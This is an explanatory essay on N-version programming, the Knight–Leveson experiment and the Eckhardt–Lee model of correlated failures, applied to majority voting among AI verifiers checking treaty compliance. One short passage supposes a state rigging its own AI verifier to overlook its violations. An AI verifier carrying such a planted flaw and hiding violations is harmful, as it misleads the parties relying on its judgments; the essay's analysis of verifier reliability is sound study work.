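# Correlated failures in N-version programming and their lesson for ensembles of AI verifiers

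## N-version programming and what independent failures would buy

N-version programming is a method of building software that keeps working when some of its code is wrong. Several teams separately write the same program from the same specification. Each team's program is called a version, and N is the number of versions. The versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and another program, the voter, compares their results and passes on the answer that more than half of them gave. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among the systems based on the idea.

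The case for N-version programming rests on the assumption that versions fail independently. Any one version will sometimes be wrong, but if the failures are independent, two out of three will seldom be wrong on the same input, and a majority vote will be much more reliable than any single version. People now reason the same way about artificial intelligence. An AI model can grade another model's work, or judge from satellite images whether a country is keeping a treaty. When nobody quite trusts one model, the obvious remedy is to ask three and take the majority. The value of that remedy depends on the same assumption, which software engineers have been testing and disputing since the 1980s.

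### One specification, separate teams, a vote

The method came out of work on hardware. Engineers had long protected circuits against breakdown by installing three identical copies and letting the majority decide, which is called triple modular redundancy. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, dates his attempt to do the same for programs to early 1975, at the University of California, Los Angeles. He first called it "redundant programming", but it was known as N-version programming by 1977, when he and Liming Chen published their account of it.

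Running three copies works for hardware because physical failures are mostly local. If a component burns out in one circuit, the other two keep working. Software faults are mistakes in design or coding, so every copy of a program contains them. When an input triggers such a mistake, all three copies produce the same wrong output, and the vote for it is unanimous. Avizienis therefore argued that each version has to be developed separately.

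The idea is older than electronic computers. Avizienis traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate computers (then people who did sums), and thought the check "still more decisive" if they used different methods. Three years later, Babbage wrote that one could arrange a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways and punch a set of cards for each. If the results agreed, he thought, we could be "quite secure" of their accuracy.

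In the version of the method that Avizienis and his colleagues developed, much of the effort goes into keeping the teams apart. Teams are not allowed to talk to each other. They send questions about the specification in writing to a coordinating team, which replies either to the team that asked or to all of them. The coordinating team stores this correspondence so that it can later search for what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", such as a casual conversation, a flaw in a manual that two teams both read, or a bug in a compiler. The organisers can also make the versions differ by prescribing different programming languages, algorithms, tools or testing methods, or by hiring people with different training. The specification is the weak point because all the teams work from it. An ambiguity there can lead isolated programmers to make the same mistake. Even a helpful hint about how to solve the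 problem can make the versions more alike, because every team may follow it.

A majority vote needs at least three versions, which is also the minimum in the standard vocabulary of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering. If no majority exists, the whole unit fails. Two versions can still be useful if there is a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes two such systems. In the Gothenburg area, the Swedish State Railways ran a pair of programs for signals and points, and any difference between their outputs turned the signal lights red. On the Airbus A310, a pair of programs controlled the slats and flaps. A large enough disagreement disconnected the system, and the crew could fly and land safely using backup procedures.

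A pair of this kind is a one-out-of-two system, which fails dangerously only when both programs fail in the same way on the same input. Disagreement between them is inconvenient but harmless.

Some people hoped N-version programming would save money. Knight and Leveson report the argument that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would compensate for individual failures. Others proposed testing two versions by running them on huge numbers of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever they agreed, which avoids the expense of working out the right answers. Someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. These proposals all assume that separately written programs rarely give the same wrong answer.

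### Faults, failures and independence

A fault is a mistake in a program's text or design, while a failure is a wrong output on a particular input. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year has a fault from the day someone writes it, but it will give correct dates until the end of February 2100, when it will insert a day that does not exist. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out the standard definitions, calls such a fault dormant until something activates it. It also defines an intermediate stage between fault and failure, the error, as a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the output.

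Faults affect a vote only through the failures they cause. Two versions with the same fault will usually fail on the same inputs, but two versions with different faults can also fail on the same input. Both cases are coincident failures, and the voter cannot distinguish them.

Bishop separates two assumptions that are easy to run together. The modest one is that separate development produces different faults, and that this makes coincident failures less likely. The much stronger one is that the versions' failures are statistically independent. In symbols, if A and B are the events that the first and the second version fail on an input drawn at random from those the system will meet, independence means

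P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If two versions fail independently, learning that the first has failed on an input doesn't change the probability that the second has failed on it too. If each fails on 5% of inputs, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the second version fails on half of the inputs that the first fails on, both fail on 2.5% of inputs, ten times as many. Measuring each version's failure rate separately would not reveal the difference, because each still fails on 5% of inputs.

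Avizienis's founding conjecture was closer to the modest assumption. He expected isolation to greatly reduce the probability of identical faults, but this doesn't specify how often failures would still coincide. Calculating reliability requires a figure for that, which can be derived by assuming independence.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Let each of three versions fail with probability p, independently. The majority is wrong when at least two of them fail. Consider first the case of exactly two failures. A given pair fails while the third version is right with probability p² × (1 − p), and there are three possible pairs, so this case contributes 3p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. Adding the two,

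3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p at 5%, exactly two versions fail on 0.7125% of inputs and all three fail on 0.0125%. The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of a single version's error rate.

| Each member wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0.725% | 0.116% |
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.001% |

When versions fail independently, majority voting helps more the more reliable they already are. If three versions each have a 1% failure rate, their majority fails less than a thirtieth as often as a single version. Voting hardly helps at a 40% failure rate, makes no difference at 50%, and makes the system less reliable above that. This is why independence was such an attractive assumption for safety engineers, whose programs were already good. Knight and Leveson describe the promised failure rate as roughly proportional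 to the N'th power of a single version's. That is right for a system that fails only when every version does. A majority of three fails when two versions do, so when failures are rare its failure rate is roughly proportional to the square of a single version's.

The formula also counts every double failure as a failure of the vote, which is a little too strict for programs that output numbers. Two versions may produce different wrong numbers, in which case there is no majority and the operators at least learn that something is wrong. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two members that fail will agree and outvote the one that is right.

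The same mathematics appeared two centuries earlier in the theory of voting, in the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two alternatives, one of them correct, by majority vote. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members err independently, then the probability that the majority is wrong falls toward zero as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). When each member errs 5% of the time, the majority in a group of seven is wrong on about 0.02% of questions.

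The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the infallibility of huge groups untenable. The problem lies in the premises, one of which is that voters are independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but even jurors who never speak to each other hear the same witnesses and share a language and habits of reasoning. When one of them is wrong, it becomes more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the others are wrong too.

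Sorting cases by their evidence may not rescue the theorem. Among trials with the same convincing liar as a witness, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but each juror is probably wrong more often than right, which violates the theorem's other premise. If each errs with probability 60%, a majority of three errs with probability 65%, and a bigger jury does worse still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a basic tension that the facts one must hold fixed to make independence plausible also make competence implausible.

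### Three verifiers and one agreement

An AI verifier is an AI model that judges whether a claim, a piece of work or a party's conduct meets a stated rule. Arms control is a natural use for one. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed a way for the United States and Russia to keep the limits of New START, the nuclear treaty that was due to expire in February 2026, without on-site inspections, which Russia opposes. The two countries would monitor each other mostly by satellite, and AI analysis of optical and radar images could detect, classify and count nuclear bombers.

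Agreements about AI itself raise a similar problem, since neither side wants to show the other its data centres. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a way round it. Both parties inspect a checking program, one runs it on secret data, and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data. Harack points out that the parties can examine such code down to the byte. This is a strong argument for ordinary programs, but a weaker one for a large trained model, because reading billions of numerical weights does not reveal how the model will judge the next site. A government might reasonably prefer a verifier that its own people had trained.

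That preference would fit past practice. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other 95% of the time instead of delegating inspection to an institution.

So take two rival states that have agreed to limit what each may keep or do at certain sites. Each state trains a verifier, and an outside body that both accept trains a third. All three receive the same evidence about a site and answer one question, whether the site complies, and the majority decides. Each verifier is wrong on 5% of cases. (The 5% is a round number for the arithmetic, with no measurement behind it.)

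A verifier can miss a violation, by returning "complies" for a site that is breaking the agreement, or make a false accusation, by returning "violates" for a site that is keeping it. A missed violation lets a state cheat, and a false accusation may wreck an agreement that everybody was honouring. Two verifiers reach a false agreement when they both accept the same false claim of compliance. Among three voters, one false agreement is enough to let a violation through.

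The 5% error rate has to hold separately for missed violations and false accusations. Suppose one site in ten is in violation, and each verifier misses 32% of violations but falsely accuses 2% of compliant sites. Its overall error rate is still 5%. Even if the verifiers err independently within each group of sites, the majority misses 24% of violations and has an overall error rate of 2.5%, more than three times the calculated 0.725%. We therefore assume that each verifier misses 5% of violations and falsely accuses 5% of compliant sites.

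If the verifiers' errors were independent, a majority vote would greatly reduce the two states' errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are in violation. One verifier alone would be expected to accuse about 50 innocent sites, and the majority of three about 7. The chance of missing any given violation would also fall from 5% to 0.725%. The states could instead treat a single "violates" as an alarm. A violation would then escape only if all three verifiers missed it, which would happen 0.0125% of the time, but 14% of compliant sites would set off an alarm. The majority vote is attractive because it reduces both kinds of error.

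N-version programming also offers some protection against sabotage. Avizienis pointed out that a hidden flaw planted in one version shows up when the others disagree with it, and that it is hard to secretly plant the same flaw in most versions. A state that had rigged its own verifier to overlook its violations would still need one of the other two verifiers to miss them too.

How often would one of them do so by accident? The three verifiers were trained separately, much as Avizienis's teams wrote their programs separately, but they look at the same evidence and may misjudge the same sites. Knight and Leveson found that programs people had written separately failed together substantially more often than independence predicts. It is therefore unclear whether the two states can rely on the 0.725% figure, which assumes that the verifiers fail independently.

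## The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the early 1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, planned an experiment whose main purpose was to measure how often separately written programs fail together. Nobody had yet properly tested whether such programs fail independently. Some researchers had assumed it and checked two versions only against each other, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both shared. Others had found shared faults but had not designed their studies to measure how often they caused versions to fail together. Knight and Leveson suspected that the assumption of independence was false, because people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

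### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for the same task, which came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and a set of parameters, and decides whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor.

The program starts by checking fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether some pair of consecutive points is farther apart than a given length, or whether some three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the conditions in pairs. For each pair, the input specifies whether both conditions must hold, whether one is enough, or whether the pair doesn't matter, and the program enters the results in a 15-by-15 grid. It gives the launch signal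 only if every entry is true in the rows the input marks as relevant.

The fifteen conditions, the 225 grid entries and the launch decision make up 241 output values. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing on an input if any of the 241 was wrong, or if the version attempted an illegal operation such as taking the square root of a negative number.

An ambiguous specification could have misled all the students at once. The Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina had already used the problem in a three-version study, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that had come up. They also gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

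The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They could consult textbooks and mathematicians, as programmers at separate companies might. They emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. On average, a student spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing the program and 27 debugging it.

Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct answers. A finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The test used a different set of inputs for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

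Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of a 28th, "gold" program from the earlier study, which had already gone through several million test cases. If the gold program shared a fault with all the students' programs, the comparison would have missed it, and the true number of joint failures would be higher than the published one. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of service, assuming that the radar picked up something unusual every ten minutes.

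### Counting the joint failures

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 (including those six) gave the right outputs on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and accounted for half of all the failures. The average failure rate was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers to estimate their programs' reliability. The estimates ranged from 75% to 100%, and most were too low.

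Yet on 1,255 inputs two or more versions failed together, and on two inputs eight of the 27 failed at once.

Some joint failures would occur even if the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect. Let p₁, p₂, …, p₂₇ be the failure rates of the 27 versions, as measured on the million inputs. For version 22, for example, the rate is 0.009656. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

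P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) = 0.981165.

The probability that version 1 fails and all the others succeed is the same product with p₁ in place of (1 − p₁), which is P₀ × p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding up the 27 terms of this kind gives the probability that exactly one version fails:

P₁ = 0.018708.

In all remaining cases more than one version fails, so

P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁ = 0.000127.

Over a million inputs, independence therefore predicts about 127 joint failures. The observed number was ten times as high.

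Could this have been bad luck? Since the inputs were random, the number of joint failures should vary like the number of heads in a million tosses of a very lopsided coin. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.000127 × (1 − 0.000127), or about 11.3. The statistic z is the number of standard deviations between the observed count and the expected one:

z = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100.

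Knight and Leveson report a z of 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of about 126 joint failures. Recalculating from their published failure counts gives an expected count of 126.8 and a z of 100.2, a difference too small to matter. They had set the threshold for rejecting independence at 2.33, which z would exceed by chance one time in a hundred if failures were independent. About 153 joint failures would have been enough to reject independence.

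A large z shows that the failures were dependent but doesn't measure how strongly, because with a million inputs even a modest excess would have been statistically significant. The table compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the versions had failed independently, calculated from the same 27 failure rates.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
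|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| One | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| Two | 551 | 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | 0.5 |

The total number of failures, 18,962, is the same in both columns, but the real failures were concentrated on fewer inputs. Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of this happening even once would have been a little over one in three.

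The tenfold excess comes from counting each input once, however many versions failed on it. For a vote among a few versions, counting pairs of versions that failed together is more informative. An input on which four versions failed counts as six pairs. Independence predicts 128 such pairs, but the experiment produced 4,550. Two versions picked at random from the 27 therefore failed together about 36 times as often as predicted.

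The dependence varied greatly between pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably not have failed together at all. Version 24 failed on 260 inputs, but no Virginia version failed on any of them.

In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved versions from both universities, which suggests that the faults did not come only from bad habits students had learned from the same teachers. By a rough calculation from their published counts, pairs of versions from different universities failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if failures were independent, and pairs from the same university about 40 times. Using programmers from universities a continent apart therefore seems to have reduced correlated failures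 only a little, at most.

### Slips, cosines and straight lines

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. The number of faults in a version poorly predicted how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed on 883 inputs, while version 22 had three faults and failed on more than ten times as many inputs.

Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result along one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in that memory location. This caused 607 failures. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j], so the program used the wrong point's coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures. Knight and Leveson were surprised that such a gross error had so little effect in a program that does little except manipulate lists of points.

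Most of the faults that several programmers shared were more obscure. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the programs compared numbers to only six significant digits, and the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees. For example, the cosines of 179.95 and 179.98 degrees are −0.9999996 and −0.9999999, which are equal to six digits, so a program that compares the cosines treats the two angles as equal.

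Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by testing whether the angle that two of the points form at the third is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer tested only for 0 degrees.

The two mistakes affected a vote quite differently. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions that had it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The rest of a program's design affects which inputs trigger a fault, so knowing that two versions share a mistake isn't enough to predict how often they will fail together.

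About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested several possible explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The next section explains the Eckhardt–Lee model, which expresses this idea mathematically. People may also make many individual mistakes, most of which compilers and testing catch, leaving the faults that reflect common misconceptions. In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or error in the specification.

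### Different mistakes, same inputs

Susan Brilliant, then a graduate student at Virginia, examined the faults in detail. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) confirmed that programmers had sometimes made equivalent logical errors. More surprisingly, they also found that some versions failed together because of mistakes with nothing obvious in common, sometimes in quite different parts of the program.

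They attributed the correlated failures to certain inputs, special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. As an invented example, suppose that three radar points lie on a straight line, with the vertex in the middle. A program that tests for this by measuring an angle fails if its author forgot the 180-degree case. Another program calculates the radius of the circle through the three points, using a formula that divides by the area of the triangle they form. That area is zero here, so this program also fails unless its author handled the case separately. The two programs use different methods and contain different mistakes, but they fail on the same input.

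*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a study of 20 programs from another experiment, also found that both related and unrelated errors can cause coincident failures.

The inputs that trigger a fault may be common or extremely rare. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps that Knight and Paul Ammann made of the failures of some of these programs. They varied two input coordinates over a fine grid, held all other inputs fixed, and marked the points where the program gave a wrong output. Each of the two faults they illustrate produced a solid patch where the program always failed. One patch was tens of billions of times larger than the other, and testing can easily miss a small one.

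Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor changes to the development process would probably do little to reduce the faults behind these joint failures. This challenged the experiment's critics, who thought a better process would have changed the result.

### The dispute

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Avizienis wrote that the results measured only the quality of Knight and Leveson's "casual programming process" and their "classroom programmers". He accused them of a "premature preoccupation with numerical results". After several years, Knight and Leveson responded publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), which is exasperated in tone but goes through the objections one by one.

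The programmers were students. Fourteen were working on bachelor's degrees, eight on master's degrees and four on doctorates (one did not return the questionnaire), and 21 had less than a year of programming experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson noted in the original paper that the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs. In the reply they added that the program of one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. Avizienis's programmers were also students. Avizienis and Lyu had stressed that theirs worked in pairs, for pay, over a twelve-week summer, but Knight and Leveson could not see why this would prevent similar errors.

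These are fair answers, but a couple of experienced programmers are too few to show how professionals in general would have done. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results. They thought it reasonable to suppose that students' errors would be more random than professionals', which would make professionals' versions fail together more often, but they had no data on this.

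The critics had a weak case that the programs were of poor quality. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment that Kelly and Avizienis had run with 18 programs. Knight and Leveson conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because the inputs in the Kelly and Avizienis experiment may have been deliberately difficult.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would be inadequate for such software, and said they had never claimed otherwise. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 inputs served only to check that each program was fit for the experiment. Still, 200 random inputs are unlikely to reveal a rare fault. A program that fails on 0.07% of inputs will pass such a test 87% of the time.

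Kelly implied that more testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, however the versions had been tested. They also cited a study by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall, who used eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults behind correlated failures. A plausible reason is that testers overlook the same special cases as programmers.

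The small size of the program was a more serious limitation. The versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines of code in the original paper (the reply gives 310 to 781, with an average of 554). Avizienis and Lyu contrasted this with their own study, in which six teams wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner in six programming languages. That program's specification was 64 pages long, while the launch interceptor's was 6. Knight and Leveson answered that the Pascal program in that study had only 1,288 lines. Both programs were tiny by the usual standards of software engineering, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. Knight and Leveson had written in 1986 that their results applied only to duplicating small pieces of a large system. They thought this was the realistic case, because few projects could afford to write an entire large system several times.

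Small, invented tasks were normal in this field. In a later thesis on software diversity, van der Meulen wrote that the programs in such experiments typically had up to 1,000 lines and differed greatly from real software. The experiment's size is therefore a reason to be careful about applying its result to large systems, but not a reason to expect large programs to fail independently.

The length of the specification led to a sharper argument. Knight and Leveson said theirs was short because they had followed Avizienis's own advice to leave out hints about how to solve the problem. But the landing program's specification prescribed algorithms in detail, and Avizienis and his co-authors had written that part of it was overspecified.

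The critics' main complaint was that the experiment had not used N-version programming. Avizienis said the 1986 paper documented neither rules of isolation nor a communication protocol, which he considered essential to the method. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definitions, and that the paper described the isolation and communication rules, which were the same as in his own work. Some of their programmers also lived 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other.

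Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about isolation. Stricter rules can prevent programmers from passing mistakes to each other, but programmers who had never met still wrote versions that failed together. Avizienis had a stronger case for another part of his method, the deliberate use of different languages, algorithms and tools. Knight and Leveson required everyone to write in Pascal and left other differences between versions to chance, so their experiment could not show how much deliberately different methods would help. In 1986 they had warned against relying on chance. They suggested that software engineers might need to find out how components fail together and change the designs accordingly, as hardware designers do.

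The critics also claimed different results. In the landing study, the teams removed 82 faults from the six versions before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance revealed five more faults, again with one identical pair, and code inspection revealed another six, all different. Avizienis and Lyu took this as evidence that versions rarely made similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not measure how often versions fail together, since different faults can make versions fail on the same input. They found no sign that anyone had tested the landing programs for independence, and no published failure rates. They also noted that identical faults made up a much larger share of those found after acceptance, although one identical pair among eleven faults is weak evidence.

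Another dispute was about what counts as a failure of the vote. Joseph argued that an N-version system produces a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors at the same time, since otherwise no wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson had counted any input on which most versions failed as a system failure. They argued that voting is meant to keep the service running, and a system that gives no answer has stopped. If stopping did not count as failure, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

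This defence works for a system that must keep running, but less well for one that can fall back to a safe state, such as the Swedish railway signals that turned red whenever two programs disagreed. It made little difference to the experiment, though. Knight and Leveson reported that another student, A. J. Margosis, had repeated the voting separately for each element of the output and got identical results.

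Avizienis even objected to the word "experiment", because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson answered that they had published the specification and described exactly what they did. By then a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, had collected similar data from 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later used the 1986 specification to repeat the experiment with programs written by AI models (*reliability via n version programming*, 2026).

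### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than is often assumed. They found that the assumption of independent failures did not hold for the problem they used, but they did not know whether this would extend to other programs. They wrote that a system of several versions may be less reliable than calculated by assuming independence, but that their result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work". They recommended delaying its use where a failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

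In lecture slides from the University of Washington, the lecturer cites these experiments as grounds for being "still completely opposed" to N-version programming. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) says Knight and Leveson "famously debunked" the independence assumption, but adds that the method does improve reliability, though not by enough to justify its cost.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming would not be their first choice for making software safer, but that they had never said people should not use it. They objected to relying on it for extreme reliability. American aviation regulators required failures of critical systems in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant no more than one failure per billion hours of operation. Nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee such a low failure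 rate.

Later specialists have largely agreed with this more limited reading. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat the independence assumption as untenable, but see clear evidence that using different versions increases reliability somewhat. They think the difficulty is working out how reliable a particular system is, which requires estimating how strongly its versions' failures depend on each other.

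## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

A year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that if some inputs are harder than others, versions will fail together more often than independence predicts, even when the teams have no contact. So the 1,255 inputs on which several of Knight and Leveson's versions failed together are not evidence that the students had talked to each other.

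### The difficulty function

The Eckhardt–Lee model treats both the input and the program as random draws. The input is drawn from everything the system might meet in use, with common inputs more likely than rare ones. The program is drawn from an imaginary population of all the programs a team might write to the specification, some more likely than others. The model uses this population because nobody knows, before a team starts work, which mistakes it will make.

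For an input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on x. If a thousand teams wrote the program and 200 of their versions failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.2. The randomness comes from which program is drawn, since a finished version either always fails on x or never does. θ depends on how the teams work, because different languages, training or tests might make different inputs hard.

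The model treats developing two versions separately as drawing two programs independently, so nothing that happens in one team can affect the other. The versions therefore fail independently on any given input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².

But the next input is unknown, so what matters for reliability is the average over inputs. Let E stand for an average in which each input counts according to how often it occurs. Then

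P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

P(both versions fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ]² is the value expected under independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Whether failures are independent depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on how high it is. Versions would fail independently if every input caused 30% of them to fail, but not if most inputs caused no failures and a few caused 5% of versions to fail.

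Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. The two sets of conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always tossed under the same set. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

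Dividing P(both versions fail) by P(one version fails) gives the probability that the second version fails when the first has failed:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

One version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software, where programming the right response to a landing in severe wind shear is harder than programming straight and level flight in perfect weather. If one version has just failed, the aircraft is probably in something like wind shear, which the other team will also have found hard to program for. In Knight and Leveson's data, a version picked at random failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs on which another version had failed (calculated from their published counts).

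How well Knight and Leveson isolated their programmers is disputed, but even perfect isolation can't remove Var(θ), the variation in failure probability across inputs. Littlewood and colleagues observe that advocates of N-version programming might consider the model's standard of separate development unattainable, but even meeting that standard wouldn't make the programs' failures independent.

### Three ways to be wrong 5% of the time

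The same reasoning applies to a majority vote of three versions, which fails on an input x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³. This is the earlier formula with θ(x) in place of p. The vote's overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all inputs, and it can differ greatly between populations of versions with the same individual failure rate.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard. Each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.5 and never fails on the others, so its overall failure rate is 5%. Two versions both fail on 10% × 0.5² = 2.5% of inputs, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. On a hard input, a majority vote of three versions is as likely to be wrong as right, so it fails on 5% of all inputs, the same rate as a single version.

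If only 6.25% of inputs are hard, but each version fails on them with probability 0.8, the individual failure rate is still 5%. On a hard input, the majority is wrong 89.6% of the time, because the failing versions usually outvote any correct ones. The vote therefore fails on 5.6% of all inputs, which is worse than a single version.

Voting works well when difficulty is spread over more inputs, with a lower chance of failure on each. If each version has a 10% chance of failing on any input in one half of the inputs and never fails on the other half, a majority of three fails on 2.8% of the harder half, or 1.4% of all inputs. This is about twice the 0.725% that would be expected if versions failed independently, but less than a third of a single version's 5% failure rate.

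| Where each version can fail | Both of a pair fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with probability 0.05 (independent failures) | 0.25% | 0.725% | 0.12% |
| Half of inputs, with probability 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.43% |
| 10% of inputs, with probability 0.5 | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6.25% of inputs, with probability 0.8 | 4% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Knowing only that each version fails on 5% of inputs is not enough to tell which row applies. The two states are in this position with their three verifiers. Each verifier is wrong about 5% of sites, but a vote among them could remove most of the errors or add some.

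As the number of versions grows, a majority fails on almost every input where more than half of the population fails, and on almost none where less than half does. The failure rate in the bottom row therefore rises toward 6.25%. If failures are independent, voting helps whenever versions fail less than half the time on average, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that this isn't enough when some inputs are harder than others. Voting does no harm on average if no input causes more than half of the population to fail. They also constructed a population for which seven versions worked best. Adding more made the system less reliable, though still more reliable than a single version.

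A one-out-of-two system is safer in this respect because it cannot fail more often than either of its versions. Even in the bottom row, it fails on 4% of inputs instead of 5%.

Even low values of θ can make calculations that assume independence far too optimistic. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable, in which no input causes more than one version in ten to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. The average failure rate is about 0.02%. A majority vote of five versions fails roughly a hundred times less often than a single version, but if failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

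Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could summarise how strongly failures depend on each other, and a small change to the case with 10% hard inputs supports their doubt. Suppose instead that every version fails on the same 2.43% of inputs, and that on the rest each fails independently with probability 2.63%. A single version still fails on 5% of inputs and a pair still fails together on 2.5%, so any correlation calculated from pairs is unchanged. Yet a majority of three fails on 2.6% of inputs, about half as many as before. Two failures are enough to make the majority wrong, so a third failure on the same input does no further damage. For a given number of failing pairs, majority voting therefore fails less often when those pairs are concentrated on inputs where every version fails.

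### Error masking

θ can be high for inputs that programmers find hard to think about, but also for inputs that nobody finds difficult, because mistakes made elsewhere in the program become visible there. According to Bishop, researchers discovered this in a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had written programs for protecting a nuclear reactor. The researchers took early versions of the programs, arranged to switch their faults on one at a time, and measured how often each pair of faults made two programs fail together. They divided this rate by the rate that independence predicts. Some groups of fault pairs had almost the same high ratio, although the faults had little or nothing in common and their failure rates differed.

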